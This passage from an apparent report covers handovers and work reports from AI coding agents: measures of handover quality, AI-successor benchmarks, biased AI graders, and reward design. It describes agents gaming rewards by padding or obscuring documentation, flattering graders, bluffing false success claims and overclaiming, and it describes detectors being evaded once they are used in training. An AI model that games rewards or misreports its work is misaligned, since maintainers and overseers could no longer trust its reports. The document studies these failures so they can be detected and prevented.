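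Every SMART document with numbers ends in a small worked example with exact expected results, which the agents turn into tests. The rebuilt tool also has to match reference models that people have checked by hand, including one of the AI model DeepSeek-V3 running on Google's chips. According to *Design Docs Are All You Need*, the tool matches them except for rounding.

This program suits the method unusually well because its output is a number that someone can calculate independently. A payment service also has to work with keys that the previous version stored and an app whose behaviour the shop may not have documented.

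With software like SMART, an auditor who reads one version of the code learns little about the next. She has to check the documents, the record of who changed them, the worked examples and the hand-checked references. A mistake in a document could appear in both the code and the tests that agents generate from it, so at least some references must come from a source other than that document. To investigate a past failure, she also needs the exact code that was running, the model that wrote it and the coordinator's log. If the team has discarded that code, they can't reliably recreate it from the documents.

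### Where the compiler comparison breaks

People already trust much code they never read. A compiler translates a programmer's code into machine instructions that hardly anyone inspects. Ferris and Bonilla trace how this trust developed after the early compiler FORTRAN appeared in 1957. Researchers proved that some translations were correct, built standard test suites, found ways to check each translation separately, and eventually proved a whole compiler correct. They also ran random programs through several compilers and compared the results.

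The precedent of compilers shows that people can stop reading code and stay in control, as long as they have something better to rely on. But that change took decades, and compilers have an advantage that coding agents usually lack.

The main difference between a compiler and an agent is that a programming language has rules that settle whether a translation is correct, while a request such as "Stop charging customers twice" does not. That request doesn't determine how long to keep the keys, for example. Osmani emphasises that an agent doesn't reliably give the same answer twice, so nobody can certify it as they would an older code generator. This makes testing harder, but it matters less, because a translator that produced a different program each time would still be safe to use if every program were correct. Ferris and Bonilla add that agents, unlike compilers, act on systems whose state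 changes and may modify their own tests.

The comparison therefore fits Bun best, because the Zig code already defined nearly everything the Rust code had to do. It also fits SMART where the documents give exact answers. It fits the healthcare platform and the payment service poorly, since part of what the software should do was known only to a person. The shop could leave the code that stores the keys unread if a good test repeated a payment after 24 hours, but someone would still have to find out whether the app stops retrying after 24 hours.

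## Can the quality of a handover be measured and trained for?

A handover can be clear, accurate and well organised and still fail to mention that the shop's app resends payments for 24 hours. A maintainer who relied on it could make the same mistake as one who had no handover. So it makes sense to define a handover's quality by how much better people change or investigate the software with it than without it. Measuring that improvement is expensive, and training agents on cheaper measures can go badly wrong.

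### Five measures

The table gives five candidate measures, with invented results for the payment service.

| Measure | Formula | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Claim support | Claims in the work report that the records support ÷ all its checkable claims | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% |
| Coverage | Needed facts that are in the handover ÷ all needed facts | 6 ÷ 12 = 50% |
| Gain in success | Success rate with the handover − success rate without it | 14/20 − 9/20 = 25 points |
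| Time to a correct change | Median time with the handover, compared with the median without it | 80 minutes, compared with over 120 |
| Faults found | Planted faults that an auditor finds ÷ all planted faults | 3 ÷ 5 = 60% |

Suppose the two unsupported claims are that the fix works with the real card company and that it covers every retry. The agent could raise its claim support to 100% by deleting those two claims, but it could also do so by deleting everything except "I edited the payment code." The measure also counts all false claims equally, however serious they are.

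To calculate coverage, someone has to decide which facts a recipient needs. Suppose two engineers who know the service list twelve facts, and the handover contains six of them, including the 24 hours. A handover with another listed fact in place of the 24 hours would also score 50%, but it would be nearly useless to a maintainer who wants to shorten the setting. The engineers may also fail to predict what a later maintainer will ask. And a fact counts as present even if it is on page 30 of a document that nobody opens.

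The gain in success is the measure closest to the definition. Forty developers get the code and have to shrink the table of keys without allowing double charges. Half of them, chosen at random, also get the handover. A hidden test repeats a payment after 23 hours, and 14 of the 20 developers with the handover pass it, compared with 9 of the 20 without. But this result applies to one change and one group of developers. The same handover might not help someone who has to change how refunds work.

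Completion times are hard to compare because some developers never succeed. Suppose everyone has two hours. Half of the developers with the handover might finish a correct change within 80 minutes, while fewer than half of those without it finish one at all, so the second group's median is known only to be more than 120 minutes. Comparing only the developers who succeeded would be misleading, because a good handover may help slower developers succeed and so raise the average time.

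To test whether a handover helps an auditor, researchers can plant faults in it, such as an approval that nobody gave or a test result from the wrong version, and count how many the auditor finds. They also need to count false alarms, as in a trial with reviewers. The result covers only the kinds of fault they thought to plant.

### How many developers would a trial need?

The 25-point gain looks large, but with 20 developers in each group it could easily be due to chance. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is:

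difference ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. For the payment service, this gives:

0.25 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30/20 + 0.45 × 0.55/20) = 0.25 ± 0.30

The trial's interval therefore runs from roughly −5 to +55 points, so the handover could do slight harm or let almost everyone succeed.

A trial would need about 60 developers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 25 points, and about 390 per group for a gain of 10 points. Borg and colleagues ended up with only 75 people in their second phase, so few research teams could run trials this large, and no company could run one for every handover.

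### Benchmarks with AI recipients

AI successors are much easier to obtain for experiments than human ones. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 software problems. A new agent then continued the work, given either the files alone or the files plus the full log, a free-form summary or a structured note. The structured note had fixed fields for what had changed, what the tests had shown, what remained uncertain, what to verify and what might need undoing.

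The table shows how often three different successors ended up with a correct solution.

| Successor | Files alone | Full log | Summary | Structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4% | 52.5% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemma | 42.5% | 49.2% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| Devstral | 34.3% | 49.2% | 43.6% | 44.8% |

The clearest benefit was that the median successor took 20% to 59% fewer steps with any of the three kinds of history. The summaries and structured notes clearly raised the success rate only for Devstral. For Qwen, the gain from structured notes was 4.4 points (interval −0.6 to 9.4), so even 181 matched comparisons didn't show whether the notes raised its success rate.

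These averages include 61 cases in which the first agent had already solved the problem and the successor only had to avoid breaking it. In the 110 cases with unfinished work, successors succeeded 14% to 24% of the time with the files alone and 24% to 28% of the time with the best type of history. Gemma did slightly worse with notes than without them on these cases. KC and Budathoki warn that notes can omit crucial evidence and that a successor may trust them too much.

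In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) tested something close to coverage. In 739 invented tasks, they checked whether a successor kept to earlier decisions, used updated facts and avoided repeating finished work. A task's score was the share of its requirements that the successor met. They compared a structured summary with an excerpt of the same length from the end of the original conversation.

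The summary raised the average score of five of the six models. Kimi K2's fell from 82.8% to 79.5%, but the share of tasks on which it met every requirement rose from 27.5% to 36.5%. Whether the summary helped Kimi depends on the measure. The stricter measure seems better for the payment service, because a maintainer who meets nine requirements but misses the 24-hour one will still cause double charges. All six models did best with the complete history. The comparison somewhat favours the summaries, because for coding tasks the model that wrote them knew which fields the successor would have to fill in.

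*Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests a project's documentation by having a model use it to answer questions. The model had to say whether the software had a certain feature, which files contained it and what technical details were missing from a description. The 4,170 entries came from pull requests, so the answers could be checked against a key. The best documentation also raised the rate at which a coding agent fixed reported problems by 20%. But the questions can't cover reasons that nobody wrote in the pull request, so documentation that leaves out the engineer's remark could still get full marks.

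None of these benchmarks has human recipients. KC and Budathoki say explicitly that their tests cover neither maintainability nor broader usefulness to people.

### Can an AI stand in for a human maintainer?

In KC and Budathoki's experiment, all three successors succeeded most often when given the full log. With the full log, the first prompt had a median length of 87,000 characters, about as long as 15,000 words of prose. Few maintainers would read that much before making a small change. An agent trained to help AI successors could learn to leave handovers that people ignore.

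Some code confuses both people and models. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and Maurer, 2025) compared programmers' brain activity with how poorly a model predicted each part of the code. Signs of confusion tended to appear in the same places and with similar strength in both.

How well a model can stand in for a person also depends on the person. In *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies*, Rong, Yadavally and colleagues (2026) gave models questions about Java code that 63 students and professionals had answered in an earlier study. The models' results matched those of professional developers best and those of students much less well. Telling a model to answer as a student didn't reliably help. AI readers may therefore be least useful for testing whether a handover can be followed by newcomers, who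 probably need it most.

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared models with 50 students on short programs that had been made harder to read. Models trained to reason step by step tended to struggle on the same tasks as the students, while other models' difficulties had almost no relation to the students'. The most experienced students did better when parts of the code had misleading names than on the original code (56% against 40%), but the models didn't show this pattern. The models were small and from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

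All three studies concern reading short pieces of code, which is only part of taking over a project. A cautious approach would be to test many kinds of handover on AI successors, then run a smaller trial with humans to see whether the same kinds work best.

### Graders that prefer polished text

Having an AI grade the handover's text is even cheaper. *Standards-Guided and Dependency-Aware Code-Level Documentation Generation* (2026) does this for documentation, using criteria from international standards and GitHub's style guide. But a document can meet a style guide and still be wrong. *RepoProbe* (2026), which tests answers to questions about whole projects, found a persistent gap between the fluency of explanations and their correctness. Its graders were more consistent when they worked through a checklist than when they gave a single score.

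AI graders also have known biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that they favour longer answers and, like people, are swayed by fake references and rich formatting. For code, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) found that graders gave too much credit for clean structure and descriptive comments and too little weight to faults that appear when the program runs. However, the GPT-5 grader in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) did not favour longer customer-service replies.

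A more serious problem for work reports is that graders may rate a false success above an honest failure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested five AI graders on agents' attempts at simulated tasks. The graders scored between 0.18 and 0.30 at telling false successes from honest failures, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored below 0.5 because they consistently rated the honest failures as worse. An agent trained with such a grader would lose reward for admitting that it hadn't finished.

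Graders usually do better when they have evidence to compare with the text. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), access to the source material raised the share of errors a grader found by 32 percentage points. But evidence doesn't remove every bias. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two graders that each inspected a database and confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows. One had also been shown a false expert opinion that the run had failed, and it marked the run as a failure despite what it had confirmed. Similarly, an agent's confident claim that it finished the task might lead a grader to pass a run that failed.

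### Why code metrics are a poor substitute

Code metrics can't measure most of a handover. The payment service's code gets the same complexity score whether or not anyone has written down the reason for the 48 hours. Metrics are also weak measures of how understandable the code is. *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020) cites a study of 121 metrics, which found that none correlated significantly with how well people understood code. A newer metric, Cognitive Complexity, did better at predicting how long people needed to understand code and how understandable they thought it was.

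That difference matters because people can think they understand code when they don't. In 19.3% of cases in the data that Rong and colleagues used, undergraduates said they understood a piece of code but answered at most one question about it correctly. *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction* (2026) found that adding warnings from automatic verification tools to the usual metrics did not improve predictions of comprehensibility. Patel and colleagues found that metrics also largely failed to predict where agents would fail on inherited code.

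### From a measure to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. A company could score a coding agent's work like this:

reward = tests passed + claim support + coverage

Each part of the reward ranges from 0 to 1. If the payment fix passes all its tests, it earns 1 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.3. The agent could raise this to 2.5 by removing the two unsupported claims, which would help the reader. But it could also bring the reward close to 3 by making only one safe claim and pasting the entire session log into the documentation, where a maintainer would hardly find anything.

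If the reward is the gain in success, the agent can increase it by writing confusing code, because developers without the handover will then fail more often. Suppose only 4 of 20 developers now succeed without the handover and 12 of 20 succeed with it. The gain has risen from 25 to 40 percentage points, but fewer developers succeed with the handover than before. The reward should therefore use the success rate with the handover, and the gain should be kept for evaluating the handover.

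Some models have learned to please a grader. Yang and colleagues describe an assistant, trained with a method called SALMON, that began ending its answers by saying how helpful or perfect they were, until its developers added a rule against judging its own performance. They also cite tests in which persuasive text with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons, so crude flattery doesn't work on every grader.

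An agent may also learn to bluff if nobody checks its claims. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a reward that a model receives for declaring a program correct, without proof and even if the program is wrong. Suppose a false claim of success scores 1 if it goes unnoticed and −1 if a check catches it, while an honest report of partial success scores 0.4. If q is the chance of being caught, bluffing scores 1 − 2q on average, which is more than honesty scores whenever checks catch fewer than 30% of false claims. A detector can catch more than 30% overall and still miss one kind of false claim so often that the agent learns to make that kind.

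The choice of training tasks matters too. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) points out that if a model can always finish its training tasks, its reward never distinguishes doing the work from saying that it did. Some tasks should therefore be impossible to finish, so that the agent can earn a reward for saying what is missing. Better work alone doesn't prevent overclaiming. When agents had to use helper agents for a review, they covered more of the material and overclaimed less overall, but they still overclaimed in 50.3% of the reviews they left incomplete.

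Punishing a model for what it reveals about itself can also backfire. *hacktrace* (2026) tested a penalty based on a model's answer to a question about its own code. With a strong penalty and longer training, the model more and more often submitted no solution. This didn't happen when the researchers refitted the detector behind the penalty on more complete data, so false alarms on honest code may have been the cause.

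### Training models to confess

In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI presented a way to reward models for honesty. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), they trained models to write a confession after the main answer and rewarded its honesty separately from the task, so a model could admit to a shortcut without losing reward for its answer. The confessions missed little of the misbehaviour in OpenAI's tests.

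For the payment service, the work report might still read "Duplicate charges fixed, all tests pass", followed by a confession that the tests had only simulated the card company. This would help only if the confession reached the maintainer, and it wouldn't necessarily make the report itself more honest. An agent also can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed. The agent that tested a plugin with a stand-in for its host program may have believed that the plugin would now start, and many overstated work reports probably come from similar unnoticed mistakes.

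Training a model to admit one thing may make it more likely to admit others. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. The models became more likely to reveal hidden goals when questioned, even under pressure to conceal them. This is encouraging, although a hidden goal is very different from an overlooked gap in testing.

Both methods change the model that does the ordinary work, so they could in theory make it worse at that work. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting the honest "personality" in an add-on that is switched off while the model writes its main answer. A coding agent could write its code and report as usual, and the add-on could then describe what was wrong with them.

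### Training for answers that people can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier trained a model to make its answers easier to check (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). They began by rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. It got better at the problems, but its solutions became largely unintelligible, and people who had 45 seconds to check each one became slower and less accurate.

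The researchers then trained two models against each other. A small verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger prover played either a helpful role, in which it had to write correct and convincing solutions, or a sneaky role, in which it had to write incorrect but convincing ones. The most effective reward was:

reward = role × V if V is above 0, otherwise −1

V is how far the verifier's score for a solution exceeds the average. Role is +1 if a helpful prover's solution is correct or a sneaky prover's is incorrect, and −1 otherwise. After each round, the verifier was retrained on a mixture that included the prover's latest solutions, so the same trick was less likely to work again.

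Over the rounds, people got better and faster at checking the helpful solutions, although only the small verifier had taken part in the training. A pilot study that the researchers say may have been flawed found that people got worse at spotting the sneaky ones. The team also tried rewarding a prover only for convincing the verifier. It learned to score highly against verifiers from early rounds even though fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. Something similar could happen if a company rewarded work reports for convincing an AI grader.

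The model that wrote clearer solutions solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the one trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided it by using two models. One solved the problem, and the other rewrote the solution in a form that was easier to check, keeping the same answer. The pair got 56.9% of the answers right, almost the same as the solver alone (57.0%), while a single model trained to do both got 22.3%. But these were small, old models, and Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

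A coding agent could similarly finish its work and let a second model write the explanation. That might suit a maintainer, but an auditor would still need the log, because the second model only has to keep the agent's answer and may give different reasoning for it. A verifier of handovers would also be much harder to train than one for school mathematics, because there is no answer key for why the agent chose 48 hours.

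### Training or checking?

Most software teams can't train the agents they use, but they can check any agent's work and have a program write part of the handover. In KC and Budathoki's structured notes, a program filled in the changed files and the latest test command from the records, so the agent couldn't misreport them.

Outside checks can only use what the records contain. For example, they can't reveal that the agent guessed the 48 hours unless it wrote that down. Training could make agents more likely to volunteer such information, which the checks can't recover if it was never recorded. It could also reduce the number of false claims that the checks have to catch.

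Using a detector to train an agent can make the detector less reliable as a measure. If a company uses FaithDetector's verdicts as a reward, the agent may learn to make the kinds of false claim that FaithDetector misses. The company should keep at least one check out of training, such as a person who compares a random sample of reports with the logs. If the detector finds fewer false claims over time while that person finds as many as before, the agent has learned to make false claims that the detector misses.
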